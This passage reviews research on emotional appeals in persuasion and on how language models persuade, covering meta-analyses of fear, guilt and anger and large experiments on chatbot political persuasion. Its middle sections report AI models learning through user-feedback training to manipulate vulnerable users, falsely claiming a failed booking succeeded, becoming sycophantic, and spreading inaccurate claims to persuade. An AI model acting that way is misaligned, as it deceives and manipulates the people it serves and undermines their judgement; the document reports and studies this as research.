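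*Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) reports that stronger guilt appeals produced more guilt (a correlation of 0.29 across 24 studies) but also more anger (0.24 across the eight studies that measured it). The amount of guilt an appeal aroused did not predict how much it changed attitudes or intentions. If guilt caused the persuasion, appeals that aroused more of it should usually have been more persuasive, unless the anger cancelled out the gain.

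Campaigners often arouse anger on purpose, but the evidence that it moves people to act is limited. Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion*, combined 55 studies with 6,805 people. Anger had no reliable effect on attitudes or intentions but a small one on behaviour, a correlation of 0.15, or about 0.30 as a standardised effect. Only 13 studies measured behaviour, and 84.6% of them concerned negotiation, where the act might be a concession to an angry opponent. The result is therefore weak evidence that people's own anger makes them act without first changing their minds, for example by joining a protest after a leaflet angers them. Anger improved attitudes only when it was mild. As it grew stronger, its effect turned negative, and strong arguments lost their advantage over weak ones.

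A moral appeal tells people that they have a duty, which may or may not arouse an emotion. According to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026), a meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and colleagues found a small positive effect on behaviour and no condition in which the average effect was negative. The appeals worked better when they stressed that not complying is wrong and when they mentioned that most other people comply. Frohly and colleagues, who combined over 400 studies of moral reminders, found an average effect of 0.24 but significant backfiring in 12% of studies. The two results are compatible because a kind of appeal can work on average and still backfire in particular cases.

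The table gives standardised effects, with the anger figures converted from correlations.

| | Attitudes | Intentions | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear (Tannenbaum and colleagues; Albarracin and colleagues) | 0.29 for all three combined | | 0.14 |
| Guilt (Peng and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Anger (Walter and colleagues) | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30, mostly in negotiations |

### When people resist being pushed

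Guilt appeals probably make people angry in part because of reactance, an unpleasant reaction to a threat to one's freedom. When someone seems to be taking away a decision that people believe is theirs, they may want it back, and the simplest way to get it back is to do the opposite of what that person wants. A reader who was about to sign a petition might close the page after reading "You must sign now, or this is your fault", even though they still agree with the petition.

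The wording of an emotional appeal can change its effect. Xu and colleagues found that assertive language weakened moral appeals, which they attribute to the threat to people's sense of autonomy. Peng and colleagues found that guilt appeals that only described a victim's suffering had an effect of 0.36, compared with 0.08 for those that also held the reader responsible. They had expected responsibility to matter because people normally feel guilty about harm they have caused. Readers may have rejected the accusation, or felt guilty about their own good fortune without being blamed. The two kinds of guilt appeal were tested in different studies on different topics, so blame may not account for the whole difference.

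Peng and colleagues found that guilt appeals worked better when they recommended a way to make amends. Appeals with a recommendation had an average effect of 0.22, while those without one had a negative effect, though only three studies were of the second kind. Some psychologists had suspected the opposite because people might feel coerced, but asking for something doesn't necessarily provoke this reactance. People who feel guilty may welcome a way to feel better, provided that they can still refuse it.

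Emotional appeals, laws and other orders can all provoke reactance, and so could a calm argument from someone who keeps pressing after being refused. But appeals to guilt and fear often come with pressure, so a persuader who intensifies the emotion may strengthen both the motive to act and the motive to resist.

### Emotion beside habit, norms and access

Anyone who claims that emotion is the strongest influence on behaviour has to compare it with more than facts. Albarracin and colleagues compared sixteen targets (things a programme can try to change). The table below gives the average odds ratios for nine of them. The last column converts each ratio into the number of people in 100 who would sign a petition if 20 would have signed anyway.

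| What the programme tries to change | Odds ratio | Signers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.16 | 22 |
| Beliefs | 1.38 | 26 |
| Emotions | 1.49 | 27 |
| Attitude to the act itself | 1.69 | 30 |
| Descriptive norms (what other people do) | 2.20 | 35 |
| Social support | 2.32 | 37 |
| Material incentives | 2.45 | 38 |
| Habits | 2.67 | 40 |
| Access (how easy the act is) | 2.99 | 43 |

Emotion had a larger effect on behaviour than knowledge and beliefs did, which is the best-supported part of the popular claim. However, its effect was smaller than that of nearly everything else in the table. For health behaviour alone, it fell below the threshold that Albarracin and colleagues set for even a small effect.

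The exact order deserves less trust than the broad grouping, as Albarracin and colleagues themselves advise. They took simple averages of meta-analyses that covered different people and different acts, so emotion may have been tested on people or acts that were harder to change than those used to test access. A programme can also change several things at once. Telling people how little energy their neighbours use may change what they think of saving energy as well as what they think is normal. *Online Interventions for Social Marketing Health Behavior Change Campaigns* also found that emotional appeals alone were associated with smaller effects. However, it found that knowledge was the most effective target for online health campaigns, whereas knowledge comes last in this table. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* (Albarracin, 2025) reuses the same odds ratios, so it does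 not provide independent support.

Comparing methods within one behaviour avoids some of these problems. In the vaccination research that Albarracín and colleagues review, information raised the odds of vaccination by 19%, and correcting misinformation had no useful effect. Reminders raised the odds by 11% and financial incentives by 26%. Making the vaccine easy to get doubled coverage. None of these methods was an emotional appeal, but the results show how much behaviour can change when people's minds may not have.

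Opening a clinic costs far more than printing a leaflet, and a charity that can only send messages can't improve access except by shortening a form or adding a link. It can still choose what its messages say, and a sentence about what other people do (a descriptive norm) costs no more than a sad photograph. Descriptive norms have a higher average effect than emotions, but a single sentence would probably do less than that average suggests, because the category also includes role models and exercise apps that keep showing users how they compare with others.

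In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested whether social pressure gets people to vote. Before a primary election in Michigan, they sent different letters to randomly chosen households. One letter reminded people that voting is a civic duty. Another listed which household members and neighbours had voted in earlier elections, and promised an updated list after this one. Official records showed that the letter about the neighbours raised turnout far more than the reminder of duty did.

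This result counts against the idea that a moral message is enough, but it is less clear whether it counts against emotion. People may have voted because they dreaded the shame of being listed as non-voters. A defender of the strong claim could also say that incentives work through emotion, because people want money, and could even say the same of access. But if every influence on behaviour counts as emotional, the claim can't help anyone choose between the photograph and the list of neighbours. The claim is informative only if "emotional" describes the message, as it does here, and by that definition the letter relied mainly on publicity rather than emotion.

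*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven short interventions on several outcomes in 63 countries. One intervention, which used alarming information about the climate to arouse negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share a climate message on social media more than any other. Participants could also raise money for tree planting by working on a tedious task, but neither the alarming information nor any other intervention made them do more of this work. The participants and the cause were the same for both outcomes, so the contrast suggests that the effect of an emotional appeal depends a great deal on the kind of act.

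### Which acts, audiences and emotions

Other research also suggests that emotional appeals have the most effect on acts that are quick, cheap and closely tied to the feeling. Albarracin and colleagues report that exercises meant to make people grateful had an effect of 0.40 on expressions of gratitude, such as writing a thank-you note, but only 0.10 on physical exercise and between 0 and 0.12 on helping others. Guilt had a correlation of 0.54 with spreading the word or complaining about a company, but practically none with buying anything. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for acts people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for acts they have to repeat. Signing a petition is about as favourable a case for emotion as there could be, so a photograph that doubles the number of signatures may still do very little for monthly donations.

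The audience matters too, though less predictably. Emotional appeals have a modest advantage over factual ones in more collectivist societies and a negligible one in the most individualist societies. Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects of fear in samples with more women, but Ng and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared emotional with factual appeals. A campaigner can do more by choosing the emotion carefully. There is reasonable evidence that fear works when the message offers a remedy people believe in, and some evidence that guilt works when the message doesn't accuse them. Outside negotiations, there is little evidence that anger gets people to act.

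For acts that people have to repeat, habit works better than arousing a feeling each time, because the feeling fades and a habit doesn't depend on it. Programmes that build habits may ask people to make a plan such as "when I get home, I will go for a run", so that a regular event prompts the act. When people are willing but something stands in their way, making the act easier usually does more than strengthening their feelings about it. For example, making organ donation the default, so that people are donors unless they say otherwise, had an effect of 0.68 in the research that Albarracin and colleagues cite, more than four times the figure they give for fear.

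## How language models produce and tailor emotional appeals

A charity that sets up a chatbot to collect signatures against narrow pig cages may tell it to appeal to emotion, or may leave the choice open. Whether the chatbot writes about a sow's misery or the price of pork also depends on the information it has about the reader, from the conversation and any stored profile, and on its training, which makes some kinds of reply more likely than others.

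The model continues a text that contains the instruction, the profile and the conversation so far. If the reader has typed "I feel sick thinking about it", comforting words become more probable because such statements often receive comforting replies in the text the model learned from. No separate component selects between appeals to pity and statistics, so researchers have to study the model's output to find out which appeals it uses most.

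### What models write by default

A chatbot's reply to a request for advice can influence the person who asked, even though ordinary chatbot conversations contain few open attempts to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined such replies from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, covering marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complex topics, and turned each post into a question. They simulated 6,000 conversations in which the simulated user replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. Another model labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each chatbot reply, from a list of 40. For comparison, the researchers collected 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts.

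Logical appeals were the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. Framing, which presents a matter in a particular light, came second at 34.3% of the models' replies, about 29 percentage points higher than in the human comments. The human comments more often appealed to negative emotions (by 10.3 points) and to the experience of non-experts (by 7.8 points). They also used time pressure and threats, which the models rarely or never used. *The Art of Convincing*, an undergraduate thesis (Jain, 2026), likewise found that a model put in the place of a human persuader tended to avoid emotional and personal tactics.

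The audit found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, but that figure isn't very informative because the labels are so broad. For instance, the labelling model was given a plain explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as an example of a logical appeal. The comparison with people is more informative because both sets of texts were labelled using the same list. It is still uneven, because upvoted comments are written for a crowd and the labelling was less accurate for them than for the models' replies.

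Encouragement and appeals to positive emotion were also among the models' six most common techniques. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. By default, then, models comfort people more often than they alarm them. This may limit their ability to get people to act, because research on human persuasion has better evidence for appeals to fear and guilt. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models use the central route to persuasion and people use the peripheral one, but the audit didn't measure how much thought the models' or people's text prompted in readers.

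Telling the models to be persuasive made them more argumentative. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while questions that invited the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. This was probably due in part to the wording of the instruction, which encouraged explanation by casting the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and telling it to convince the user that its answer was correct. A model told only to get a signature might behave differently.

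### What changes when the prompt asks for emotion

A single word in the prompt can change the style of an appeal. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, tested 12 older models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral on controversial topics such as the death penalty and climate change. One prompt told the model to use "emotional arguments" to change someone's mind, and another asked for "rational arguments". Both gave the listener's gender and the level of one of their personality traits. A baseline prompt simply asked for arguments and also left out the personal details, so the emotional and rational prompts are better compared with each other than with the baseline.

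The researchers measured the replies with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that calculates what percentage of a text's words belong to categories such as sadness, certainty or cause. The emotional prompt produced the most emotional language. With that prompt, words for feelings and judgements of good and bad made up about 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text. Words for anxiety and sadness also became more common, but stayed below half a per cent even in the models that used them most. Nearly every model used more positive than negative wording.

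Two results were less expected. The emotional prompt also produced more words associated with thinking than the rational prompt did. The researchers took this as a sign that emotional persuasion combines well with reasoning, but it may only reflect how the program counts words. The program ignores a word's role in the sentence, so "think what her life must be like" adds to the score for thinking although it offers no argument. Words about causes, which are closer to actual reasoning, were more common under the rational or baseline prompt in all but two of the models. The second unexpected result was that the rational prompt produced more angry words than the emotional one, so asking for rational arguments evidently doesn't remove feeling from the text.

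Four researchers also read 517 of the replies, looking for six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They counted a principle as present if at least three of the researchers saw it. Under the rational prompt, models mostly cited authorities and pointed to what other people do or believe. Under the emotional prompt, they appealed more often to the reader's past commitments, to liking, to scarcity and to what other people do or believe. A charity can therefore get a different kind of appeal, as well as a different tone, at no extra cost. The experiment did not test whether readers felt or did anything as a result of these texts.

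### Training that rewards emotional influence

A model may also learn to appeal to people's feelings without being asked. If developers reward replies for winning users' approval, the training reinforces whatever earns approval, including flattery.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate and deceive users. They started with a small model from Meta that its developers had trained to be safe, and had other models play users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model on this feedback. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them to give in. In another setting, where a booking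 had failed, the model learned to say that it had gone through.

Most real users presumably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers reran the first setting with only 2% of users approving of harmful replies. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable 2% and give everyone else sensible advice, even when the details didn't say outright that those users were gullible. On Klenk's account, this would probably count as manipulation. But the researchers had set up the simulated users to approve of harmful replies. The experiment shows that training can produce this behavior if such users exist, but doesn't measure how many there are.

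A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that had restrained this behaviour. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

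*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in other real conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them, which broadly means weakening their ability to judge and decide for themselves. This is only suggestive, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Still, a developer who trained on such ratings might be rewarding the wrong replies.

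Companies may also reward engagement, such as the time people spend with a product. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a related incentive by training two small models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote competing versions of sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, and were trained on the versions that 20 simulated people preferred. After training, one model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the other model that share fell. Both models' campaign messages became more populist, with phrases such as "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", though nobody had asked them to stir up anger. The audience chose between texts and couldn't leave, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding time spent would do. Such a reward could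 plausibly teach a chatbot to make leaving feel unkind, as some companion apps do.

Training meant only to make a model friendlier can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user included a false belief in the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad but stated no false belief.

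Retraining of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also matched the originals on most tests of general ability, so they had probably not become less capable overall. This is good evidence that warmth itself was responsible, at least when produced this way. A warm model that agrees with a sad person's mistake may make it harder to give up, even if the model isn't meant to persuade anyone.

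### Inferring mood and personality

To tailor an appeal, a system has to find out something about the reader and adapt the message to it. Mood is easiest to detect when people state it, as they did in the warmth experiment. Otherwise, a text chatbot has to infer mood from wording, while one that processes speech could in principle also use pitch, pace and hesitation.

Personality is harder to infer. Psychologists usually describe it using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings). When Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts, the models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That was about as accurate as earlier programs built for the purpose, but not very useful for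 classifying individuals. If a charity used estimates this accurate to send one appeal to anxious readers and another to calm ones, dividing them at the midpoint, about 41 readers in 100 would get the wrong appeal, assuming the scores follow bell curves. Choosing at random would give 50 the wrong one.

Real interviews gave no better results. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found correlations of at most 0.27. The models gave much the same answers when asked again, so their errors were consistent, and they tended to rate people moderate to high on the traits. Step-by-step reasoning didn't make their estimates of individual traits more accurate.

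*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) reports a more favourable result. People recorded their passing thoughts or kept daily video diaries, and the models' personality scores agreed with people's own ratings about as well as established methods do, or better. However, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the researchers didn't test the models against the judgement of friends or family. The kind of material may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, since a diary reveals much more about what someone feels and cares about than a request to fix a spreadsheet does.

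### Whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

An accurate profile is useful only if a tailored message works better than a good general one, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological traits could be more persuasive on consumer, health and political topics. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found at best mixed gains from targeting political messages, since the general versions already persuaded people. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much more persuasive than human opponents in debates when it had a few facts about the person it was debating. But GPT-4's advantage over humans could also reflect other strengths, such as fluency.

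Shen and colleagues collected conversations in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some the model had a hidden aim, and in some it had a profile of the user. The researchers then gave four models each transcript and the person's first rating of a relevant belief, and asked them to predict the person's rating after the conversation. If personality and background strongly affected how people responded, adding the profile should have improved the predictions, but only one of the four models improved noticeably. GPT-4o's predicted changes had a correlation of 0.460 with the real ones without the profile and 0.453 with it. This evidence is indirect, since a model might fail to use a profile that mattered, but it suggests that what people say in a conversation is more useful than a list of their traits.

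In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model needs to plan with theory of mind to persuade people, which means finding out what a listener knows and wants and using that to choose what to say. In their game, a persuader had to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader was either a person or o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The persuader knew all the effects of each proposal, while the listener knew only some of them. Revealing two particular facts would win the listener over, but revealing everything would lead them to choose a different proposal. The persuader could see what the listener knew and valued in half the games, and had to ask in the rest.

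The table shows how often the listener ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Listener | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: people | Visible: o3 | Visible: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| A person playing an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| A person with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the listener wanted. It asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed more than twice as many facts. With human listeners in the hidden condition, it asked even fewer questions, about one every two games, but persuaded them at least as often as human persuaders did. The model relied on supplying a lot of information, which fits the habits Poungpeth and colleagues found in everyday replies.

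Part of this success came from the listeners. People volunteered what they wanted to know, which the program never did. They could also go along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program kept its first choice. People playing a role almost never chose worse than the program would have from the same facts, so o3 doesn't seem to have won by fooling them. Moore and colleagues suspect that when listeners held their own views, persuaders also changed what those listeners cared about.

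The 94% figure is the most striking evidence that knowing the listener helps, but it comes from only 18 games. The researchers also excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because listeners' first choices didn't match the preferences they had given in a survey. With looser exclusions, the difference between o3's results with preferences hidden and with them visible was no longer statistically reliable. The result against the program is firmer because it rests on about 200 games. In those games, o3 made far better use of the listener's preferences than people did once it could see them. A model that rarely asks what someone wants may therefore still tailor its message well if a company's stored profile includes that information.

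## What changes opinions in conversations with AI

Language models supply facts readily, but facts may not be what changes people's minds. If stories or moral appeals would win more support for a ban on pig cages, a charity would do better to have its chatbot use those. Several large experiments since 2025 have compared these approaches, mostly on political questions and using opinion ratings to measure the effect.

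### Eight strategies compared

The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which 19 models argued for 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average.

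Talking with a model changed opinions more than reading a message from it. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. That study was smaller and could easily miss a difference of three points, so the larger experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are probably the better guide.

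For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts, most of them based on research into how people persuade each other. They describe the prompts as follows.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of good facts and evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the listener's own moral values |
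| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views first, then argue |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
| Debate | Combine techniques taken from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Use any or none of the strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. No other prompt beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. According to GPT-4o's grading of a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the models mostly used the strategy in their prompt, so the weaker results did not arise just because the models ignored their instructions.

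The choice of prompt mattered more than several things that worry people about AI persuasion. Giving the model information about the listener added only about 0.4 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. How developers refined a model after its initial training could matter more than that increase in computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

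The researchers also trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. At each turn, it chose from at least a dozen candidate replies. This added 2.3 points to the effect of models that anyone can download and modify. With this method, one model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need a leading company's best system to persuade people this well.

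### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the information prompt's success to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the interval around it runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the counts, so it doesn't depend on how a program counts claims.

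Researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. A model given the information prompt may also write longer or more confident messages, and either could help to persuade. Results for individual models in the third experiment also suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Each cell in the table below gives the average for the other seven prompts, followed by the figure for the information prompt.

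| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With the information prompt, every model made more claims and changed opinions more. Grok-3 made the most claims but had less effect than GPT-4.5, which made far fewer. The prompt increased GPT-4.5's effect by about 0.36 points for each extra claim, and Grok-3's by about 0.13. Grok-3's extra claims may have been less relevant or less believable, or people may stop taking in new facts after the first twenty or so.

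Every model also became less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. By this measure, 81% of claims across all the experiments were accurate, but with the information prompt more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate. The reward model made models more persuasive and also lowered their accuracy, though by much less (2.2 percentage points).

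False claims probably persuade no better than true ones and are instead a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to keep producing facts about a topic such as pig farming will presumably run out of reliable ones and start to guess. Across all the conditions tested by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict the persuasive effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. They also told one model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This second test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

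The researchers estimated how far AI could move opinions if someone who cared only about results combined whatever works best. They picked out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training was predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations, the models made about 22 claims each time, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

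### Voters and candidates

People usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's opinions about candidates. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 people talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations had three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

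Afterwards, the two groups in the United States differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Because the models had pushed the groups in opposite directions, these gaps would be roughly twice the effect of one model compared with a neutral conversation. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of typical political advertisements.

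Effects were much larger for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked with a model in favour were 22.7 points more supportive afterwards than those who talked with one against. Strong opponents who talked with the model in favour were 14.8 points more supportive than a control group, whose model argued that cats are better than dogs. That estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 6 to 24 points, because there were only 99 strong opponents. Even so, the contrast with the presidential race suggests that how settled an opinion is matters more than which strategy the persuader uses.

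In the United States, talking with a model that supported one candidate shifted people's stated preferences towards that candidate, mostly among those who had favoured the other. It also raised supporters' stated chance of voting, by 2.4 points for Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris model and 2.6 points for Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump model. The researchers had also told the models to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but this had no detectable effect.

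In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the models to keep the conversation general and avoid specific facts about the candidate. The gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Because participants were randomly assigned to each version, this is stronger evidence for the value of facts than a correlation with claim density. The prompt for the models without facts asked for analogies and metaphors in a positive, respectful tone, but didn't ask for emotional appeals. These models also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance. The comparison therefore shows how much less persuasive the models were without facts and some of the reasoning, but not how persuasive an emotional appeal would have been.

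Lin and colleagues also had two models score the conversations for 27 strategies, including stirring up anger, arousing enthusiasm and telling stories. AEI, summarising the election experiments and those of Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that chatbots persuaded best when they stayed calm, offered evidence, acknowledged concerns and appealed to widely shared values. Strategy scores are weaker evidence because nobody assigned the strategies at random. A model may tell a story only after facts have failed to persuade a stubborn listener, which would make stories look ineffective. And since the prompts called for a positive and mostly fact-based approach, there can't have been many conversations in which the model tried to stir up anger.

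The models were less accurate when they argued for the more right-wing candidate. In the United States, claims for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale than claims for Harris. The gaps in Canada and Poland were smaller. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI can end up "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

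### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, some of them experts, in three experiments on attitudes and a fourth on donations. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. All the AI persuaders used the information strategy.

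| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI was more persuasive than either group. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

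The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

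The other change was to slow the AI down. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers delayed each of the AI's replies by about 92 seconds on average and used the prompt to keep messages to about 55 words, adjusting the target every day because models don't follow word limits exactly. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People talked with the slowed and fast versions for nearly the same number of turns, so the fast version's lead didn't come from holding their attention for longer.

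Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of claims it makes per conversation. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. On such a scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

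This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available, but weaker evidence that the number of claims explains it. The slowed AI differed from the fast one in length and speed as well as in the number of claims. It also made 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters it tied with made only four or five, as their rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or something else about their messages may have made them as persuasive.

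### Why claims persuade

If claims change people's opinions, they might do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little support. A longer list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular listener, such as the price of pork. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish these possibilities with their data.

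Such conversations count as rational persuasion when people change their minds in response to a reason, such as a fact they needed. If they are merely impressed by a stream of statistics, they have been persuaded through the peripheral route, and the chatbot may have bypassed their judgement even though it sounded factual.

Listeners don't appear to have been checking what they heard. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They may still have thought hard about the claims, but few people could check a figure about farm costs in the middle of a chat. If people can't tell which claims are accurate, the accuracy of persuasive AI depends on whoever builds and runs it.

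### After the conversation

Opinions that changed during a conversation partly changed back afterward. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a referee in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the published peer-review file.

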